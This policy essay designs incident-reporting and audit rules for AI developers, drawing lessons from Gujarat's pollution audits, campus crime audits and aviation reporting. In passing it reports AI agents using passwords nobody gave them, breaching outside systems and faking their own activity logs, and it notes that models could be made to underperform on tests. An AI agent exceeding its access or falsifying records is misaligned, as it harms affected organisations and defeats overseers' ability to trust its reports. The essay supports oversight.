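In 1996 Gujarat's High Court began requiring plants that could cause heavy pollution to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured air and water pollution, and sent the readings to the regulator. The rules looked strict on paper, since auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false readings.

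But each plant chose its own auditor, so auditors with a reputation for leniency got work. Plants and auditors said a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, about $200. A proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, but plants that disclosed a price paid 24,000 on average, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

The trial covered 473 plants in two regions. For a randomly chosen half, the researchers changed four things:

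- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor 45,000 rupees, whatever the readings showed.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

The other plants kept the old system, and near the end of the trial the engineers repeated some of their readings too. The auditors had reported dust from boiler chimneys at between 75% and 100% of the legal limit for 73% of these plants, and above the limit for only 7%. The engineers found 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. If the plants had been aiming to pollute just within the law, the engineers' readings would have clustered there too, so the auditors must have been making up numbers.

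Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely passed 29% of readings. The new system cut that share by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at plants researchers had assigned to them than at plants that had hired them, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest people. Some false reporting remained. Auditors under the new system still put 39% of dust readings just below the limit, compared with the engineers' 14%.

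Plants under the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction was in water pollution at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose. The 0.21 estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11, although the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were real.

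The trial can't separate the effects of the four changes, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy began to affect pay, which suggests the bonus mattered, but the researchers didn't randomize its timing.

Re-checking reports is harder for AI incidents. An engineer can measure a chimney's emissions again ten days later, but a break-in can't be repeated, so re-checking a report of one works only if the developer has kept the logs.

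### What happened when campus audits ended

The Clery Act, a federal law, requires American universities to publish counts of campus crimes, and the Department of Education occasionally audits the universities. Law professor Corey Rayburn Yung studied 269 universities with at least 10,000 students, 31 of which the department had audited. During the audits, the number of sexual assaults those 31 reported rose by about 44%, according to the University of Kansas' *Professor* (2015). After the audits, the number fell back to a level statistically indistinguishable from the one before. Reports of aggravated assault, robbery and burglary showed no such change.

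The audits might have prompted more students to come forward, which would raise the count even if a university had always reported honestly. Yung accepts that publicity can have this effect, according to The Prospector (2015). But most audits got little publicity. Pacific Standard's *University Assault Audits Don’t Tell the Full Story* reports that a large news database contained only 17 articles about the audits from before 2009.

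Pennsylvania State University was an exception. Its reported rate rose 14-fold during an investigation that followed the scandal over Jerry Sandusky, a former football coach there. Publicity could easily explain much of that rise. In a simple average of percentage changes across the 31 universities, Penn State alone would add about 42 percentage points, though its effect would be much smaller if Yung pooled the universities' reports first.

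The department might also have audited universities in unusually bad years, after which the numbers would have fallen anyway. HuffPost's *When The Feds Leave, Colleges Go Back To Underreporting Sex Assaults* reports the same drop after random audits, which makes this explanation less likely. Yung's paper, as quoted by Ms. Magazine, claims only that the results are "consistent with the hypothesis" that universities ordinarily undercount.

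The pattern can arise without a conspiracy. Yung told HuffPost that some administrations deliberately keep the numbers down, while elsewhere an official or campus police officer tends to disbelieve victims. Either practice becomes routine, and staff take more care while someone is watching.

Universities that were fined, at up to $35,000 per violation, went back to their old reporting levels just like those that weren't. The department had completed only 54 audits since 2001, among more than 11,000 institutions, so a university that had just been audited had little reason to expect another.

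In Gujarat, by contrast, the chance of a repeat visit was the same after a check as before it. The outside review of OpenAI's agents was closer to a campus audit, because it covered 18 days and then ended. A rule would be harder to game if an outside team re-examined a random fifth of a developer's closed cases every quarter, including those the developer had decided not to report. A developer that wrongly closed ten cases a year would have an 89% chance of having at least one re-examined. It could still avoid detection by never opening a case, so the rules on what to report and what to monitor matter as much as the audits.

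### Triggers that a log can settle

Under California's law, a developer must decide whether its model used deception and whether an event showed "materially increased catastrophic risk". A trigger based on observable facts would leave the developer less to decide. For example, a rule could require a report whenever an AI agent run by the developer used a password or key that nobody had given it, or connected to an outside system that wasn't on the approved list for its task.

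An engineer could check both facts in network records without having to determine what the agent intended. The Hugging Face breach would qualify because of the passwords alone. The posts on the German wiki would presumably qualify under the second part of the trigger, whether or not OpenAI considered them a security incident. A company therefore couldn't avoid reporting by defining incidents narrowly or by reclassifying them.

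A reporting rule works better when its trigger is an observable fact that a company can change only by becoming safer. Being observable isn't enough by itself, because an employer can lower its injury count by closing wounds with adhesive strips instead of stitches. Under the password rule, a developer that wants fewer reports has to stop its agents from using stolen passwords.

The approved list is the weak point, because a developer could approve the whole internet for every task. Many products need to visit any website a customer names, so the list would suit training and internal tests better than released products. A regulator could require developers to finalize the list before each test and to justify any blanket approval.

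Fixed triggers also go out of date as AI systems fail in new ways. Arnold and Llerena want agencies to have the power to revise what developers must report. They would also require developers to report information that is unexpected, or that reveals advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking. This category would be a useful addition to observable triggers but a poor replacement for them, because a developer could always claim it had expected the event.

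### A low threshold and a short form

Gujarat's auditors put readings just below the legal limit, and Network Rail's staff recorded injuries just below the reporting threshold. Lowering a threshold moves the disputed cases down to events that matter less, though people will still be tempted to record events as just below it. If a rule covers only break-ins that cost at least $1 million, a developer has a reason to estimate the damage at $900,000, but a low estimate wouldn't keep the event out of the count if the rule covered every break-in.

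A low threshold is reasonable only if each report takes little work. Arnold and Llerena suggest wide categories for light reports and narrower categories for more demanding ones. When an urgent report would interfere with stopping an incident, they would accept a simple notice first and the details later. For AI developers, this could mean a one-page notice within 72 hours and a full report within 30 days if the incident affected anyone outside the company.

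Short forms make it easy to file a bare description, as Cruise did even on a more detailed form. Specific questions would help:

- Did the agent reach a system outside the company?
- Had staff seen earlier signs of the same behavior?
- Did the agent hide or alter any records?
- How long did the company take to notice, and how?

A false "no" is harder for lawyers to defend than a summary that omits something. A developer could still answer "not known" to everything, so it should have to replace those answers in the 30-day report or explain there why it can't.

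The form also has to define what counts as one incident. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether repeated failures of the same kind are one incident or many. One workable rule is to require a notice for each outside organization affected, or for each test run if the incident stayed inside the company. Each notice would also state how many agents took part and how many actions they took. A developer would then gain little by merging events, since readers could recalculate the total using a different unit.

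### Who else would know

Second-source checks can reveal incidents that a developer missed, misread or hid. Several outsiders hold suitable records, but each sees only a part:

| Who holds the records | What they can show | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cloud providers | Which customer's machines sent the traffic, and when | The developer may be a major customer, or may own the data center |
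| Affected organizations | Break-ins, damage and stolen data | They may not know whose agent it was |
| Outside researchers | Traces on public sites, such as the wiki posts | They can't see private systems |
| Customers | Misbehavior in products | They can't see training or internal tests |

A regulator could check an AI developer's incident reports against outsiders' records. Any organization that traced an intrusion to the developer would file a standard one-page notice, and cloud providers would have to answer the regulator's questions about traffic. Every quarter, the regulator would match outsiders' notices with the developer's own. If outsiders had reported 20 incidents and the developer had reported 15 of them, its reporting share would be 75%.

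Publishing that share would change what a company gains by not reporting incidents. Nancy Cantalupo, then at a higher-education association, made a similar argument to HuffPost about campus assaults. She proposed student surveys. A large gap between the number of assaults in a university's survey and the number it reported would look more embarrassing than a high count, so the university would have a reason to close the gap.

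The two lists will never match perfectly. The Center for Public Integrity's *Sexual Assault on Campus* reports that a victim advocacy program at Florida State University logged 57 sexual assaults, while the university had recorded an average of 26 sexual offenses. But counselors at such programs also record assaults that happened off campus or before a student enrolled, which don't belong in the official count. When an AI incident is missing, the regulator should likewise ask why before issuing a fine.

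Developers could try to pay others to stay silent, as Uber paid the hackers who breached it. A law could void any agreement that stops an affected organization from notifying the regulator. A developer that runs its own data centers would be harder to check, because no separate cloud provider would hold its traffic records.

Severity ratios, like the one that exposed Network Rail's missing reports, need no outsider. The equivalent for AI developers would compare how often a safeguard stopped an agent with how often an agent got through. Suppose one developer reports 200 stopped attempts and 4 breaches, while a rival with similar models reports 6 stopped attempts and 4 breaches. The rival may be leaving out stopped attempts, or its safeguards may rarely stop anything, and either possibility would justify a visit.

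There is no normal ratio to compare with yet. Sidhu and colleagues note that AI, unlike older high-risk industries, has no widely used system for recording near misses. The first few years of reports could establish a normal ratio, but once developers knew it, they could pad their near-miss counts with trivial cases. Developers with a good ratio should therefore still face random checks.

### Logs and the discovery clock

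If a reporting deadline starts when a company discovers an incident, the company has an incentive to discover it late or never. Arnold and Llerena describe the same problem with risk assessments. If a developer has to report what an assessment finds, but no rule sets how thorough an assessment must be, the developer's safest choice is to skip it.

The remedy is to require companies to look for incidents and keep the evidence. The EU's AI Act requires logs for some AI systems, and these must be kept for at least six months. *Beyond Predictable Paths* points out that the Act doesn't specify what to record when an agent uses a tool, writes to its memory or delegates work to another agent. An attack that builds up slowly may also be discovered after the logs have been deleted. OpenAI published one of its October 2025 cases eleven months later, by which time a company following a six-month rule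 could have deleted the evidence.

A stronger rule would require frontier developers to keep two years of logs for every tool an agent used, including the time, account and destination. It would cover training and internal tests as well as products. Because OpenAI's agents faked some of their own activity logs, the records should come from a system that the agents can't edit.

The reporting deadline could then run from when the developer's records first showed the incident. Suppose a monitor sends an alert on March 1, nobody reads it until March 20, and the developer has 15 days to report. The report is due on April 4 if the deadline runs from when someone reads the alert, but on March 16 if it runs from the alert itself, so the developer gains no time by ignoring the alert. The earlier start would be too strict if monitors produced thousands of false alarms a day, and it might tempt a developer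 to make its monitors less sensitive.

A regulator could test for that. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal by Rahman (2012) in which whoever hired a monitor would secretly change something and see whether the monitor reported it. At an AI company, the regulator could arrange for a harmless agent to contact a decoy server, then count the days until the notice arrived. The company could game this test only if someone tipped it off, so very few people there should know about it.

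These duties would burden developers more than filling out a form, because developers would have to store a great deal of data, some of it about their customers, and privacy law limits how they can use it. They could reduce both problems by keeping the full content of flagged actions and only the destination and time of the rest.

### Making an honest report cheaper

Better detection won't produce prompt reports if companies still lose more by reporting incidents than by hiding them. The self-reporting inequality implies that a regulator can reduce what a company loses by reporting, as well as increase what it loses by hiding. A rule for AI developers could waive the fine for an incident reported within 72 hours, unless the company had been reckless, and fine companies 1% of annual revenue for deliberately omitting an incident. A company with $20 billion in revenue would risk a $200 million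 fine, compared with California's maximum of $1 million.

A developer could exploit the waiver by waiting until a journalist called and then filing a report as if it were prompt. To prevent this, the 72 hours should run from the first alert in the logs. People harmed by the incident should also keep their right to sue, even though that leaves the developer with liability the regulator can't remove.

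Making reports mandatory removes another penalty for honesty. Arnold and Llerena observe that under a voluntary system, companies that offer information attract more scrutiny than those that don't cooperate. If every company has to file, no company stands out just for filing a report.

Confidentiality gives people even less reason to avoid reporting, and European aviation offers a detailed model. Under EU Regulation 376/2014, pilots, controllers, mechanics and certain other staff must report listed safety events within 72 hours of becoming aware of them. They normally tell their employer, which has another 72 hours to inform the authority. Employers generally can't punish staff over what they report, and authorities can't use the reports to assign blame. The protection doesn't cover willful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk. If the employer finds a safety risk, it must send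 the authority its preliminary analysis within 30 days.

A personal legal duty to report makes suppression harder, because an engineer whose manager tells her to keep quiet can answer that the law requires her to report. An AI version of this rule could require anyone who runs training or tests, including contractors, to notify a named safety officer. If the company didn't pass the report on to the regulator within 72 hours, whoever reported the incident could do so directly, with the same protection that American air traffic controllers get when they report their own mistakes.

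Aviation's confidentiality would work less well for AI. Europe has many airlines, but the world has so few frontier AI developers that readers could often guess which one had filed an anonymous report. Complete secrecy would also keep the public from comparing companies or learning about harm to others. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the basic facts of any incident that affected an outside organization and keep the technical details and employees' names confidential.

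These rules help little if a manager's bonus still depends on a low incident count. A rule could follow RSSB's advice to Network Rail by barring AI developers from tying pay to their incident counts and barring public agencies from ranking bidders by those counts. Developers and agencies could instead use the reporting share or the time from first alert to notice.

Release dates also give AI developers a less direct incentive to underreport. A team that earns a bonus for launching a model in June has a reason not to open an incident case in May. Staff who don't share in the bonus should therefore decide which cases to open and close. A ban on ranking companies by incident count would take away a simple way for investors and customers to compare them, and no law can stop a newspaper from making its own ranking.

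### California's registry and the choice of auditor

Recent AI laws have begun to regulate auditors, but they leave out what made the Gujarat system work. On September 9, 2026, California Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. From January 1, 2029, AB 1405 bars anyone who isn't on a state registry from conducting a "covered AI audit". This is a check of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). SB 813 adds a voluntary tier of state-approved verification organizations.

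Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains that neither law requires AI developers to get an audit, though an audit may reduce a developer's legal liability. Auditors can't take a job if a financial or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They also can't review their own earlier work, and they must keep their reports for at least ten years.

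Gujarat also certified auditors, limited repeat work and threatened to withdraw certificates, but its auditors still falsely passed 29% of readings. Mondaq's account doesn't mention random assignment, central payment or re-checks in California. According to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, argued that industry can't "simply grade its own homework". But a developer that chooses its own auditor still has some control over the assessment.

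Milad Pira, an assistant professor at California State University, Bakersfield, says in KERO's *California creates independent AI auditors* that independence depends on whether the auditor can tell the truth without consequences, not on "who writes the check". His test is sound, but who paid still mattered in Gujarat, because the main consequence of telling the truth was losing the client. Paying auditors centrally and assigning them at random removed that consequence.

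A covered audit could also confirm that a developer has a procedure for reporting incidents without checking whether the developer reported them. To check that, an auditor would need to sample closed cases and raw logs.

The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both laws, saying they would create a separate Californian regime while national and international standards were still developing. The cost of complying with a separate regime is a fair concern, especially for smaller companies. OpenAI supported the laws, Xinhua reports.

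Newsom went further on September 18 with an executive order that moved some of the deadlines up by about a year. The order also raised the possibility of placing verification organizations inside frontier AI companies. Giving these organizations permanent access would avoid the drop that followed campus audits, as long as the developer couldn't replace one whose findings it disliked.

Compulsory audits are arriving first for companion chatbots. California's SB 1119 requires the companies that run them to have independent child safety audits, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. Legislators in Illinois and New York were considering annual third-party audits for frontier developers in June 2025, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. A developer can't decline a required annual audit, but if it still hires the auditor,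 the arrangement has the same flaw as Gujarat's old system.

A state with a registry could fix this fairly cheaply by charging each frontier developer a fee, paying auditors from the pooled fees, assigning them at random, and having a different team repeat a fifth of their work. It may be harder to find enough qualified auditors who don't also want consulting work or jobs at the companies they check.

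### A law that tightens at the tenth incident

Some legislators may prefer to wait for evidence before regulating AI strictly. They could pass a law that stays light until a developer has reported ten serious incidents in a year, then requires the state's permission for each new model. Such a law is meant to match the rules to the danger, but it would give a developer that has reported nine incidents a strong reason to avoid reporting a tenth.

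Suppose reporting an incident costs a developer 2 million, and being caught hiding one costs 20 million. With a 30% chance of exposure, hiding has an expected cost of 6 million, so the developer reports. Now suppose the developer has already reported nine incidents, and a tenth would trigger the stricter rules, which would cost it another 50 million. Reporting the tenth incident then costs 52 million. If the developer hides it, there is a 30% chance that it pays the 20 million penalty and the stricter rules apply anyway. The expected cost of hiding is therefore 30% of 70 million, or 21 million, so the developer hides the incident.

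More generally, let *r* be the cost of reporting, *s* the penalty for hiding, *p* the chance of exposure and *T* the cost of the stricter rules. On the last report before the rules tighten, the developer reports only if

*r* + *T* ≤ *p* × (*s* + *T*)

With the numbers above, the developer has a financial incentive to hide an incident once the stricter rules cost more than about 5.7 million. Waiving every other cost of reporting wouldn't remove that incentive, because the stricter rules alone cost 50 million and the expected cost of hiding is only 21 million. The penalty for hiding would have to rise from 20 million to about 123 million.

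Developers have less reason to withhold earlier reports. If an early report raises the chance of reaching ten reports by only 10 percentage points, it adds 5 million to the expected cost, and the developer still narrowly prefers to report. The state should therefore expect many companies to report eight or nine incidents and few to report ten, much as pollution readings in Gujarat clustered just under the limits.

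Counting incidents across the whole industry spreads the cost but doesn't remove the incentive to hide them. If the developer bore a fifth of the 50 million, the decisive report would cost it 12 million and hiding the incident would cost it 9 million, so it would still save 3 million by hiding. Its competitors would also want it to stay quiet, because they would bear the rest of the 50 million.

Legislators could tie stricter rules to something other than a developer's own count:

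| What makes the law tighten | Effect on reporting | Main problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The developer's own reports | Makes the decisive report very costly | The count stops just below the limit |
| Incidents that outsiders find | Removes most of the extra cost of reporting | Misses internal incidents and rewards silencing outsiders |
| Incidents that outsiders find and the developer didn't report | Rewards reporting | May rest on very few cases |
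| What the models can do | Doesn't depend on reports | Developers could perform badly on tests on purpose |
| A fixed date | Doesn't depend on reports | The date may be too early or too late |

If the state counted only unreported incidents, the same threat would encourage honest reporting. The developer's tenth report would cost it 2 million, because the report wouldn't trigger tighter rules, while hiding the incident would still have an expected cost of up to 21 million. To avoid punishing honest mistakes, the state could tighten the rules only after the developer failed to report several incidents that it should have found in its own logs.

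Capability would be a better trigger than incidents for rules about dangerous models, since a state shouldn't have to wait for an incident to learn that a model can hack. OpenAI has asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements, according to Xinhua. Such rules need independent testing for the same reason that incident reports do. Having rules take effect on a fixed date is cruder but almost impossible to game, and legislators can postpone the date if the danger turns out to be small.

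### Would broad reporting flood regulators?

A low threshold could produce more reports than anyone can read, which is why the FAA investigated only its more serious radar alerts.

A regulator can learn from every notice while investigating only a few. Suppose AI developers file 5,000 one-page notices a year, and 50 of the incidents affected someone outside the company. Sorting the notices at ten minutes each would take about 830 hours. Investigating those 50 incidents and a random 2% of the rest, at 40 hours each, would take about 6,000 hours. All of this would require roughly four full-time people. More incidents with outside victims, or investigations as complex as the one at Hugging Face, would raise that number quickly.

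A developer might flood the regulator with thousands of trivial incidents to bury a few serious ones. The fixed questions make this harder, because the developer would have to give false answers to make a serious incident look trivial. A random check of 2% of reports would probably miss any single false answer, but it would have a 45% chance of catching at least one out of 30. A heavy penalty for false answers would make that risk not worth taking.

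The burden on developers deserves more attention than the burden on regulators. Sidhu and colleagues warn that large numbers of alerts already create a lot of work for the people who check them, and engineers filling in forms aren't fixing the problem. Reporting triggers that software can detect in the logs would let a developer fill in much of the notice automatically. Developers could also report minor cases in a quarterly batch, so that the 72-hour deadline applies only to incidents that reached someone else's systems. Arnold and Llerena favor periodic reports for many events and cite an argument from METR and similar organizations that a regular schedule removes the incentive to rush assessments before a launch.
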